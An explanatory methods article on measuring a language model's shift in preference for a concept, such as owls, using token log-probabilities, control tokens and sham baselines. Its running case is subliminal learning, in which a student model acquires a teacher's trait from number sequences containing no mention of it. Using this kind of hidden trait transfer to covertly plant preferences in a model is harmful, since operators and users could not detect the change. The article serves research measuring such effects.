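# Measuring a language model's preference for a concept with token log-probabilities

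## What the measurement asks and what it reads

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word-part that could come next. If the text is a question about favourite animals, one of those probabilities is for "owl". Researchers record that probability before and after they change the model, and use the difference to measure how far the change moved the model towards owls. The method takes little compute and detects shifts far too small to show in a handful of answers. However, the probability also shifts for many reasons unrelated to owls, and most of the work in a sound measurement goes into separating those shifts from a real change in preference.

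### From text to log-probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with a space attached, and the same word can be a different token when capitalized. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can read and write.

Software splits the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, into tokens. It converts each token into a list of numbers and runs the lists through the layers of the network. This run, called a forward pass, produces the next-token distribution, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability. The probabilities add up to 1. To write an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks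 the end. The measurement needs only the first forward pass, before the software picks a token.

The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces logits, which are raw scores, one for each token, and can be any real number. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the function with a vocabulary of four words, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The table below uses their logits but replaces their words with animal names. Its last three columns show the same model after a hypothetical change that raises only the logit of "owl", by 1.

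| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Logit after | Probability after | Log-probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.2 | 0.443 | −0.814 | 1.2 | 0.389 | −0.944 |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.328 | −1.114 | 0.9 | 0.288 | −1.244 |
| lion | 0.1 | 0.148 | −1.914 | 0.1 | 0.130 | −2.044 |
| owl | −0.5 | 0.081 | −2.514 | 0.5 | 0.193 | −1.644 |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. It is zero for a certainty and negative for everything else, and each tenfold drop in probability lowers it by about 2.3 nats. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a rise of 0.69 nats means the probability has doubled, whether from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 20% to 40%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) scores 50-token passages in a single forward pass by adding the tokens' log-probabilities, which is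 numerically more stable than multiplying 50 small probabilities. The same method works for an animal name that takes two or three tokens.

The table also shows why a single probability is hard to interpret. The probability of "lion" fell by 12% although its logit did not change, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability of "owl" rose. "Owl" became 2.4 times as probable, rather than the 2.7 times that adding 1 to its logit would have given if the denominator had stayed the same. However, the difference between the log-probabilities of "owl" and "lion" rose by exactly 1 nat, from −0.6 to +0.4. Comparing the word of interest with other words therefore recovers the change made to its logit.

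### What changes the model

The measurement usually tests the effect of one of three interventions. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on more examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that the network computes with. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message; it changes the context but not the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines a steering vector as a direction in the model's internal activations that shifts the model's behaviour towards some trait when added during a forward pass. The model after the intervention is the treated model, and the model it is compared with is the baseline model.

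### The running case: owls and numbers

An experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, combines two of these interventions. The researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They had this model, the teacher, write about 30,000 number sequences. They then filtered out every completion that was not a plain sequence of numbers, which removed between 23% and 38% of completions across the animals and trees they tried. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, chosen at random. The student had never had the owl prompt, and its training data did not mention owls.

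They then asked the student many times for its favourite animal and scored its preference as the share of sampled answers that named the teacher's animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the paper, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

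The 12% comes from a control student, which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned on a second dataset of the same size, generated by GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt. Training on thousands of number sequences may change how a model answers questions about animals, regardless of how the numbers were generated. In a comparison with the original model before fine-tuning, all of that change would look like an effect of the owls. The control student is a sham baseline, meaning a model that has gone through the same kind of intervention with the concept left out.

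Cloud and colleagues named the effect subliminal learning. It occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same model. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference on to a student built on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment using open models as both teacher and student. They asked each student 50 free-form questions and measured how often the responses expressed the trait. Their control was a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. They describe the three interventions as nearly equivalent, because the teacher's system prompt acts largely like a steering vector and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student.

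Their results were also less consistent. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, than in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer in the Qwen model. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore expect some small effects and some null ones, and needs a measure that can tell them apart.

### Counting answers or reading probabilities

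A difference between 12% and 60% shows up in a few dozen answers from each student. Counting answers works less well when the probabilities are small. Suppose the probability of "owl" is 0.01% in the baseline model and 0.1% in the treated model, a tenfold rise. A researcher who samples 1,000 answers from each will get no owls from the baseline model nine times out of ten, and none from the treated model more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs somewhat more than 10,000 answers from each model.

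Measuring the size of the rise takes even more samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a share $p$ of yes-or-no scores in $n$ samples as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. By that formula, estimating the baseline's 0.01% with a standard error of one tenth of that value takes a million answers. The ratio of the two probabilities has a relative error at least as large as that of the less precise one. One forward pass through each model gives both probabilities with no sampling error.

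Counting samples is uninformative for rare outputs in general. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when an output's probability is far below $1/n$, its share in $n$ samples is almost always zero, so counting cannot distinguish a very rare output from one that is ten orders of magnitude rarer. That paper addresses the harder problem of estimating how often a given token ranks first across a distribution of inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) needs special estimators for the same problem because it studies probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. For a single fixed prompt, the softmax computes the token's probability directly, so no estimation is needed.

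Reading probabilities also helps with common answers. A model's average score over a set of questions varies with the choice of questions and with which answers the software happens to sample. Miller shows that scoring each question by the probability of the answer token eliminates the variance from sampling. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly over the questions, this removes two thirds of the total variance, the most that any amount of resampling could remove. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it.

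Counts also depend on temperature, a setting by which the software divides all the logits before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "owl" in the table's first columns would drop from 8% to 2% of sampled answers and "dog" would rise from 44% to 59%, even though the model is the same. Log-probabilities refer by definition to a temperature of 1, so two laboratories that use them are at least measuring the same quantity.

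The measurement only works if the answer comes in the first token or tokens, with no written reasoning before it. If a model writes a chain of thought first, its next-token distribution shows how the reasoning will begin and contains little information about which animal the model will finally name. For such cases, Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question instead.

Token log-probabilities can be sensitive enough to reveal a single step of fine-tuning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect unannounced changes to a model served through an API. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output with its log-probabilities, repeats this a few times and tests whether the averages have changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other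 methods in the paper's comparison.

The log-probabilities moved even though the fine-tuning data were ordinary chat transcripts and the prompt was a meaningless letter. They are therefore sensitive to fine-tuning, but they also shift for tokens unrelated to its content. A rise in the log-probability of "owl" after training on numbers generated by an owl-loving model is weak evidence of a preference until the researcher knows how the log-probability of "lion" changed, and how both changed in the sham baseline.

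Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, return log-probabilities, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A word with a probability of 0.01% may well fall outside that list. Identical requests also return slightly different values, because other users' requests share the same batch and successive requests may run on different hardware. Small shifts are much easier to measure on a model whose weights the researcher can download and run.

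### The procedure, and what "preference" means

The researcher picks a target token that stands for the concept ("owl") and several control tokens, comparable words that the intervention is not expected to favour ("lion"). They also choose neutral prompts, which make the target a possible answer without favouring it over the controls. They run each prompt once through the treated model and once through the baseline model, preferably a sham baseline, and record the log-probabilities of the target and the controls. They then subtract the baseline's values from the treated model's to get the change in each token's log-probability. From these changes they calculate a fold increase, the factor by which the target's probability has grown, adjusted for the growth of the controls. They use a significance test to compare this increase with the variation between prompts and between training runs, and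 check a sample of written answers to see whether the model's behaviour has moved in the same direction.

"Preference" here means a given model's tendency, after given prompts, to produce one word rather than comparable words. This tendency may have little to do with the thing the word names. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied how models choose among several acceptable answers, such as names for a child. They examined 29 features of the answers, including length, alphabetical order, popularity and sound, and found that models tend to have strong, reproducible leanings for or against some of them. An unmodified model might favour "owl" over "lion" merely because the word is shorter. This is a reason to report the change between two models rather than the level in either. Reporting the change does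 not fully solve the problem, since an intervention could strengthen a leaning towards short words and raise the probability of "owl" along with "cat" and "dog".

Other researchers use "preference" in a richer sense. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) treat preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. They tested 20 models by having each model carry out the tasks it picked. Models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, than when it was creative. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) requires, at minimum, that a model's choice between options stay the same when the options are reordered or relabeled. Otherwise, the choice is a response to surface form and expresses no preference. A next-token reading from one prompt cannot meet either standard, because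 the model carries out no task and the prompt is never reworded.

The probability of "owl" after a prompt measures how likely the model is to write that word there, not how strongly it likes owls. A tenfold increase could mean that the model has acquired a favourite animal, or that it has become more likely to write "owl" after any prompt. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that what a model's output probabilities can plausibly mean depends on how developers train and run it. In a model trained only to predict text, the probability is roughly an estimate of how often such text continues with "owl". That interpretation is less reliable for chat models, which developers train further towards responses that people rate highly.

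## Choosing the target and control tokens

To measure a preference for owls, the researcher first chooses a vocabulary entry to represent the concept. A vocabulary usually has several entries for "owl", and reading the log-probability of the wrong one can hide most of a real shift. The researcher then chooses the words to compare "owl" with, which determine whether the result reflects a preference for owls, for animals in general or for short words.

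### One word, several tokens

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually store a common word both with and without a leading space. Counting capitalized versions, one word can have as many as six forms, according to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026). Each form has its own row of numbers in the model, and training adjusts that row only when the form occurs. Punctuation adds more forms. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that use 22 distinct GPT-4 tokens, not counting plurals.

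The text just before the answer determines which form of the target word is natural. After "My favourite animal is the", with no space at the end, the natural next token is " owl", with a leading space. After an opening quotation mark it is "owl", and at the start of a chat model's reply it may well be "Owl" or "Owls". If the prompt ends with a stray space, the probability of " owl" drops simply because the token would add a second space.

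*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how the space before an answer letter affects scores on multiple-choice tests, in which software reads the probabilities of the letters A to D after the string "Answer:". Meta's open model Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" (number 35) and " D" (number 423). All 15 models in the study scored higher on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, when the software read the letter together with its space. This also changed the top model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The largest gain on any of the study's six benchmarks was about 11%.

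A fold increase compares the same token's probability in two models, so an unnatural form of the token distorts it less than it distorts a ranking of models. The distortion can still be a problem if the intervention changes which form the model writes. For example, fine-tuning on lower-case text could move probability from "Owl" to "owl" without making the model more likely to name an owl.

### Combining the forms

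The solution is to measure the probabilities of several forms and combine them. The numbers below are invented, for a prompt that any of the three forms could follow.

| Token | Baseline model | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| " owl" | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| " Owl" | 0.05% | 0.50% |
| " owls" | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Measuring only " owl" shows no change. Measuring the most probable form in each model shows a rise from 0.40% to 0.50%, or 1.25-fold. Summing the probabilities of all three forms shows the true increase in the probability that the next token is a form of the word, from 0.50% to 1.00%.

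*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) measures how language models judge moral scenarios by comparing two families of tokens. One family contains "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", and the other contains their four opposites. Shi added the probabilities within each family, took the logarithm of each total and subtracted one from the other. Adding the probabilities first gives the chance that the model produces any one of the forms in a family. Adding log-probabilities would instead multiply the probabilities, as if the forms appeared in sequence.

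Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used the larger probability instead. They trained models to answer questions about another model's internal activations, and measured the probability that the answer would be a hidden word such as "leaf". In Qwen3-8B, the open model they used, "leaf" and " leaf" are separate tokens. The form without the space is usually natural after an opening quotation mark, and the form with the space may be natural in mid-sentence, so they took whichever was more probable. The larger of two probabilities is at least half their sum, so this shortcut can understate the total by at most a factor of two. It works well when only one form is natural, but badly when the intervention moves probability between forms, as in the table.

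The sum is therefore the safer default. It should include the same kinds of variants for every control word as for the target, so if the owl sum includes capitals and plurals, the lion sum should too. It should also avoid counting any variant twice. If the tokenizer splits " owls" into " owl" and "s", the probability of " owl" already includes the plural, so the plural should not be added separately.

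A long list of forms can still be incomplete. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) lists the names of ten animals in singular and plural, with and without a capital, and with and without a leading space. This gives up to 80 spellings, of which only 43 were single tokens in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The researchers trained a student directly on the next-token probabilities of a teacher that preferred bears, after deleting all 43 tokens from the training signal. The student's preference for bears fell sharply but stayed above that of a control student. The researchers could not rule out that other tokens related to bears accounted for the remaining difference.

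### Words that take several tokens

Some animals have no token of their own. If the tokenizer splits a word into the pieces $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability of the pair after a prompt $x$ is

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid x) = P(s_1 \mid x)\,P(s_2 \mid x, s_1).$$

To score a word that spans several tokens, the researcher appends it to the prompt, runs the network once and reads the probability of each token given the text before it. The word's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as in the first section's example of 50-token passages.

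Longer words tend to get lower totals, since each extra token adds a negative number. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens can overcorrect for this. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared the two scores on verbs whose singular takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the averaged score of the singular was always higher than the score of the plural, whichever was grammatical. For example, suppose a word's first token has a log-probability of −6 and its second token is nearly certain given the first, at −0.1. The sum is −6.1 and the average is −3.05, so averaging makes the word look about 21 times as probable as it is. The sum is the log-probability the model gives the sequence, so it is the score to use for a fold increase.

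A word can also be split into tokens in more than one way. The tokenizer always produces the same split, but the model gives some probability to the others. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, note that an exact calculation would add up the probabilities of all the splits. In an ordinary model, the tokenizer's own split should hold most of the total, because training text normally contains that split.

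### The leading-space error

Pimentel and Meister also describe a more common mistake, which Oh and Schuler found at about the same time (*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, 2024). A token such as " owl" marks where a word begins but not where it ends. The next token could be "et", making the word "owlet", so the probability of " owl" covers every word that starts with that token, not just "owl".

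Oh and Schuler compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron". The naive method multiplies the probability of " mat" by the probability of "ron" given " mat", which is at most 1, so "matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat", even in a sentence where a mat makes no sense. They also prove that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1. If the model is certain that the next token is " mat" and that "ron" follows, the naive method gives "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2.

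Both papers correct the error by including the end of the word:

$$P(\text{word} \mid x) = P(\text{its tokens} \mid x) \times \frac{P(\text{a new word starts} \mid x, \text{its tokens})}{P(\text{a new word starts} \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the total probability of all tokens that begin a new word, taken at the position after the word. The denominator is the same total taken at the position before the word. One forward pass over the prompt and the word gives both totals, with no change to the model.

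The denominator cancels when comparing two words after the same prompt. The numerator matters when the target token also begins another plausible answer. Suppose a vocabulary splits "antelope" into " ant" and "elope", and the token " ant" has a probability of 0.5%, of which 0.2% comes from the word "ant" and 0.3% from "antelope". If fine-tuning doubles the probability of "antelope" and leaves that of "ant" unchanged, the token's probability rises to 0.8%. Without the correction, this would look like a 1.6-fold increase for the word "ant".

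Oh and Schuler point out that the correction has its largest effects where a space is unlikely to come next, such as at the end of a clause, where the model expects punctuation. A one-word answer, such as the name of a favourite animal, often comes in that position. A full stop, a closing quotation mark or the end-of-reply marker should therefore count as the end of the word, just as a space does. Otherwise the correction would penalize "owl" for ending a sentence.

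### Several words for one idea

Even an exact probability for "owl" misses answers such as "barn owl", which start with a different token. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. A model divides its probability among all the strings that could come next, so strings with the same meaning take probability from each other. In one example, a question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only listed option that makes sense, but much of the model's probability goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A.".

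Their correction divides the probability of each answer $y$ after the full question by its probability after a short string that indicates only the type of answer:

$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{domain string})}$$

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the domain string is just "because". A rare phrase has a low probability after either string, so dividing its probability after the full prompt by its probability after the domain string largely cancels the effect of rarity. The ratio measures how much the full prompt raises the phrase's probability relative to the domain string, and its logarithm is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information.

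Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. It gave the best score, or tied for it, on 62.5% to about 87% of the sets, depending on model size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 53.5%, while averaging log-probabilities over tokens scored 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag's wrong answers are often strange in themselves, and that dividing by an answer's general probability discards that information.

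They also checked that competition was the cause. They reversed each item in a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option. With only one string to score, nothing competes, and the raw, averaged and corrected methods gave identical results. In one item, the answers "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, a 55-fold difference in probability between two equally good explanations. In the reversed version, the shared sentence scored about −12 after either one.

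A fold increase already removes part of the problem. The probability of "owl" is the probability that the model names an owl in any words, multiplied by the share of those answers that use the plain word. If the share is the same in both models, it cancels when the researcher divides one probability by the other. But the share may differ. Suppose the probability of naming an owl in any words doubles from 1% to 2%, while the share for plain "owl" falls from 80% to 30% because the treated model prefers "barn owl" or "snowy owl". The probability of "owl" then falls from 0.8% to 0.6%, although the model names owls twice as often. The simplest way to discover such a switch is to read a sample of answers from both models. The researcher can then add the missing phrases to the target's family.

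The domain string also shows whether the question about favourites contributed to the rise in "owl". The question contributed nothing if "owl" rises as much after "The animal is" as after "My favourite animal is". Tang and colleagues ran a stricter check, with arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts after which an animal would be very unnatural. In their student models, the increase was much larger after preference prompts than after the unrelated ones.

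### Why the target needs controls

Measuring only the target's probability cannot distinguish a preference for owls from a general increase in animal words. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) defines a successful transfer as a rise in the target's probability relative to both the original model and a sham baseline. This is a sound way to compare models, but it includes no control tokens. If training on the owl-loving teacher's numbers made the student more likely to mention animals of any kind, the result would count as a successful transfer even if the student did not prefer owls to lions.

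Control tokens close this gap, and the softmax makes the comparison exact. The log-probability of a token $t$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

$$\log P(t) = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

For a control token $c$ at the same position in the same model, the denominator is the same. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes it:

$$\log P(t) - \log P(c) = z_t - z_c$$

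The difference between the target's and the control's log-probabilities depends only on their two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels within each model, even though it differs between the baseline and treated models. The change in this difference from the baseline to the treated model is therefore the change in the target's logit minus the change in the control's.

The denominator also cancels for families of forms, because every member has the same one. This leaves the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z}$ over the target's family minus the same quantity for the control's family. For words of several tokens, only the first tokens' denominators cancel, because they share a position. The later tokens follow different text, so their denominators stay in the result.

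The next table shows the effect of the subtraction. The baseline model puts 20% of its probability on animals, including 0.5% on "owl" and 2% on "lion". The third column shows the result of raising every animal's logit by 1, as fine-tuning might do if it only taught the model to answer the question directly. In the fourth column, the logit of "owl" rises by 2 and those of the other animals by 1.

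| | Baseline | All animals +1 | "Owl" +2, other animals +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "owl" | 0.50% | 1.01% | 2.70% |
| "lion" | 2.00% | 4.05% | 3.98% |
| other animals | 17.50% | 35.40% | 34.80% |
| all other words | 80.00% | 59.54% | 58.52% |
| log P(owl) − log P(lion) | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.39 |

In the third column, the probabilities of "owl" and "lion" have both doubled, so the difference between their log-probabilities is unchanged. A report that gave only the target would seem to show a clear preference for owls. In the fourth column, the probability of "owl" has risen 5.4-fold, or 1.69 nats, but 0.69 nats of that is again an increase for animals in general. Subtracting it leaves 1 nat, a 2.7-fold increase specific to owls.

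### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, give these two parts names. They compare pairs of complete answers to a question $q$, one expressing a concept ($A_p$) and one expressing its opposite ($A_n$), such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They divide the probability of each answer into a utility, which is the chance that the model produces a valid answer at all, and a preference between the two:

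$$P(A_p \mid q) = P(u \mid q)\,P(p_p \mid q), \qquad P(A_n \mid q) = P(u \mid q)\,P(p_n \mid q)$$

The two preferences add up to 1. The utility is the same in both equations, so it cancels in their ratio. The logarithm of this ratio is the preference log-odds, which equals the difference between the log-probabilities of "owl" and "lion". Adding the equations gives the utility, $P(u \mid q) = P(A_p \mid q) + P(A_n \mid q)$, and its log-odds are $\log \frac{P(u \mid q)}{1 - P(u \mid q)}$.

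For "owl" and "lion" in the table, the utility is 2.5% in the baseline, 5.1% when the probabilities of all animals rise and 6.7% when that of "owl" rises further. The corresponding utility log-odds are −3.66, −2.93 and −2.64. The preference between "owl" and "lion" changes only in the fourth column, where "owl" rises further.

The factorization assumes that, for a given question, the preference for a concept is independent of the ability to produce a valid answer. Xu and colleagues adopt this assumption from earlier work that treats concepts as mutually orthogonal directions inside the model. The arithmetic always holds, since any two probabilities can be written as a total and two shares, but the total may not measure a competence that supports both answers equally. For example, "My favourite animal is a" can be grammatically followed by "lion" but not by "owl". An intervention that made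 the model less accurate in its use of "a" and "an" would raise the probability of "owl" relative to "lion", and the formula would count the poorer grammar as a preference for owls.

The table shows another problem with using a pair of single words. Only the logit of "owl" changed between the third and fourth columns, but the utility also rose because "owl" is part of the total. Treating every animal except "owl" and "lion" as an invalid answer is also too strict for a question about favourite animals. The combined probability of all the animal words better measures whether the model is still answering the question.

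That combined figure is worth reporting because a broken model can't be detected from the preference log-odds alone. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors and of two kinds of weight change in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The preference log-odds rose roughly in proportion to the strength at first, then flattened. The utility log-odds peaked near zero strength and fell as the intervention grew in either direction. A strongly steered model could therefore make "owl" much more probable than "lion" while giving both words less probability than before.

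### What makes a good control

A control should be another plausible answer to the same question. For a question about favourite animals, "lion" is a better control than "table", because anything that makes the model answer more directly will raise the probability of "owl" and "lion" but not "table". The control should also fit the grammar of every prompt. If all the controls are longer than "owl", a stronger tendency to choose short words will look like a preference for owls, so the set should include words such as "fox" and "cat".

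Similar baseline probability is less obvious as a requirement, since the cancellation works for any two tokens. It matters because interventions can change the spread of the whole distribution as well as adding to particular logits. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies every logit by a factor $\beta$. The difference between target and control then changes by

$$(\beta - 1)(z_t - z_c),$$

which is zero only if the two had the same probability to begin with. Take a target at 0.01% and a control at 10%, a gap of 6.9 nats. If the treated model's distribution is flatter, with $\beta = 0.8$, the target gains 1.4 nats on the control. That is an apparent fourfold increase, with no change in which animals the model ranks highest. With a control at 0.02%, the same flattening produces an apparent increase of only 15%.

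The most popular answers are poor controls for a rare target. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the model's preference for "dragon" before fine-tuning was even higher than in the original results. "Dragon" would therefore be a poor control for an animal that the model almost never names.

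Controls should also have the same number of tokens as the target, preferably one, so that the denominators cancel completely. The researcher should choose them before seeing the treated model's probabilities. Suppose the log-probabilities of 20 candidate animals each shift at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The largest fall will be about 0.56 nats on average, so choosing that animal afterwards as the only control would make the target's probability appear to rise 1.75-fold relative to the control from noise alone. Choosing controls by the baseline model's probabilities is safer, because those probabilities contain no information about the intervention's effect.

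Close relatives of the target are harder to use as controls because training can raise their probabilities too. Suppose training on numbers generated by an owl-loving model raises the log-probability of "owl" by 2 nats and "hawk" by 1, but leaves "lion" unchanged. The probability of "owl" then increases 7.4-fold relative to "lion" and 2.7-fold relative to "hawk". Both figures are correct, but the first measures a preference for owls over unrelated animals and the second a preference for owls over other birds of prey.

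The evidence suggests that a model's preference for unrelated animals usually changes little. Tang and colleagues found that transfer was concentrated on the target animal. According to the reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B, the original experiment also trained students on numbers from teachers that loved other animals, and these students' preference for the animal in question was near zero in all but one or two categories. The probabilities of words related to the target are less stable. In Tang and colleagues' bear-loving teacher, tokens related to bears appeared among the ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. It is therefore sensible to keep words closely related to the target out of the control set and report them as a separate group. If "hawk" and "eagle" rise about half as much as "owl", the model has probably moved towards birds of prey as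 a group, which a figure for "owl" alone would not show.

### One control, the strongest rival or an average

A single control is easy to explain, but any unrelated change in that word's probability distorts the result. If the log-probability of "lion" falls by 1 nat for an unrelated reason, "owl" appears to rise 2.7-fold. If the researcher instead averages the log-probabilities of six controls, including "lion", the same fall makes "owl" appear to rise by only 18%.

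Suppose each word's log-probability shifts by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the target and the average of $K$ controls then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/K}$, which is $1.41\sigma$ for one control, $1.08\sigma$ for six and $1.02\sigma$ for twenty. Most of the improvement comes from the first six controls. Adding more can't reduce the standard deviation below $\sigma$, because averaging the controls doesn't remove the random shift of the target, "owl". A longer list is still useful for estimating $\sigma$ and for a rank test, which counts how many controls rose at least as much as the target.

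Another option is to compare the target with its strongest rival. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) score an answer by taking each token's logit, subtracting the highest logit of any other token in the vocabulary, and averaging these margins over the answer. In one set of experiments, where a question had several acceptable wordings, they took the best score among them. For a single token, a positive margin means that the token ranks first, so greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely token, will output it. The margin is therefore useful for judging whether behaviour is about to change, but it measures small shifts in preference poorly because the rival may be "dog" in one model and "The" in another, or even another form of the target, such as " Owl". Averaging over a fixed set of controls keeps the comparison the same across models.

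*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) adapts the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One of its prompts defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The target token is "forest", and the control token is the competing answer "hospital", which the ordinary meaning of "doctor" favours. The score is the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital". A neutral version of the prompt replaces "doctor" with a word of weak meaning, such as "class", and keeps both answers the same. The difference between the neutral and original scores measures how much the familiar meaning of "doctor" interferes.

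Wang averaged the neutral score over six replacement words for each item. These replacements are words in the prompt, not control tokens, but averaging over them likewise reduces the influence of any one word. For the "doctor" item in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the original prompt scored 8.03 nats and the neutral prompt with "class" scored 16.78, giving an interference of 8.75. Averaging over six words gave 8.61. The 0.14-nat difference is trivial for an effect this large, but it would matter in a study of preference shifts, where it corresponds to a 15% increase.

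Across 176 items, four prompt formats and 11 models, the average interference was positive in every model, from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. A regression on these results supports matching controls to the target. Interference was 0.11 nats higher for each additional nat by which the competitor led the target in an ordinary prompt, and 0.65 nats higher for each tenfold difference in word frequency. A difference in token count had no detectable effect (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.31). The coefficients will not apply to fold increases, because the study compares two prompts in one model and a fold increase compares two models on one prompt. They still show that the size of a shift can depend on how well the two words are matched at the outset.

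Wang also compared summed log-probabilities with per-token averages. The mean result for each of the 11 models was positive under both, and only one of the 44 combinations of model and redefinition type changed sign. On redefinitions such as "small means big", the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B went from +0.34 with sums to −0.59 with averages. This agreement is limited evidence that the two scoring rules are interchangeable, because Wang chose single-token answers wherever possible, and both rules give those the same score. The scoring rule can determine the direction of the result when the target and control differ in length and the effect is small.

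The difference between two words' scores also doesn't show which score changed. In a further experiment, Wang copied internal activations from the neutral prompt into the original one and looked at each logit separately. In Gemma-2-2B, the target's lead grew by 3.89 nats because its own logit rose by 0.17 and the competitor's fell by 3.72. Changes in individual logits need careful interpretation, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change any probability. Log-probabilities don't have this ambiguity. A results table that gives the change in log-probability for the target and each control, next to the adjusted figure, shows whether "owl" rose or "lion" fell.

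## Writing neutral prompts and reading the probabilities

After choosing the words, the researcher needs a neutral prompt, one whose wording gives no reason to choose the target, "owl", over "lion" and the other controls. "Which animal hunts silently at night?" is not neutral because it describes an owl, and "Which bird do you like best?" is not neutral because it excludes the lion. Even with a neutral prompt, every baseline model will give some animals higher probabilities than others.

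A prompt that leans towards owls also limits how far the probability of "owl" can rise. If the baseline model gives "owl" a probability of 50%, no intervention can more than double it. To find such prompts, the researcher can run each candidate through the baseline model and compare the log-probability of "owl" with the average for the controls. If "owl" leads the controls by 3 nats more on one prompt than on the others, that prompt's wording probably hints at owls.

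### Open, preference and content-free prompts

Any animal is a valid answer to the prompt "Name an animal." The probability of "owl" after this prompt measures how readily the model gives an owl as an example of an animal. A preference for owls may well raise this probability, but so may training that has merely made the word more common in the model's output.

"What is your favourite animal?" is a direct question about the preference, but a chat model may begin by explaining that an AI has no favourites. The first token is then "As" or "I", and every animal has a low probability. An intervention that makes such disclaimers rarer will raise the probabilities of all animals.

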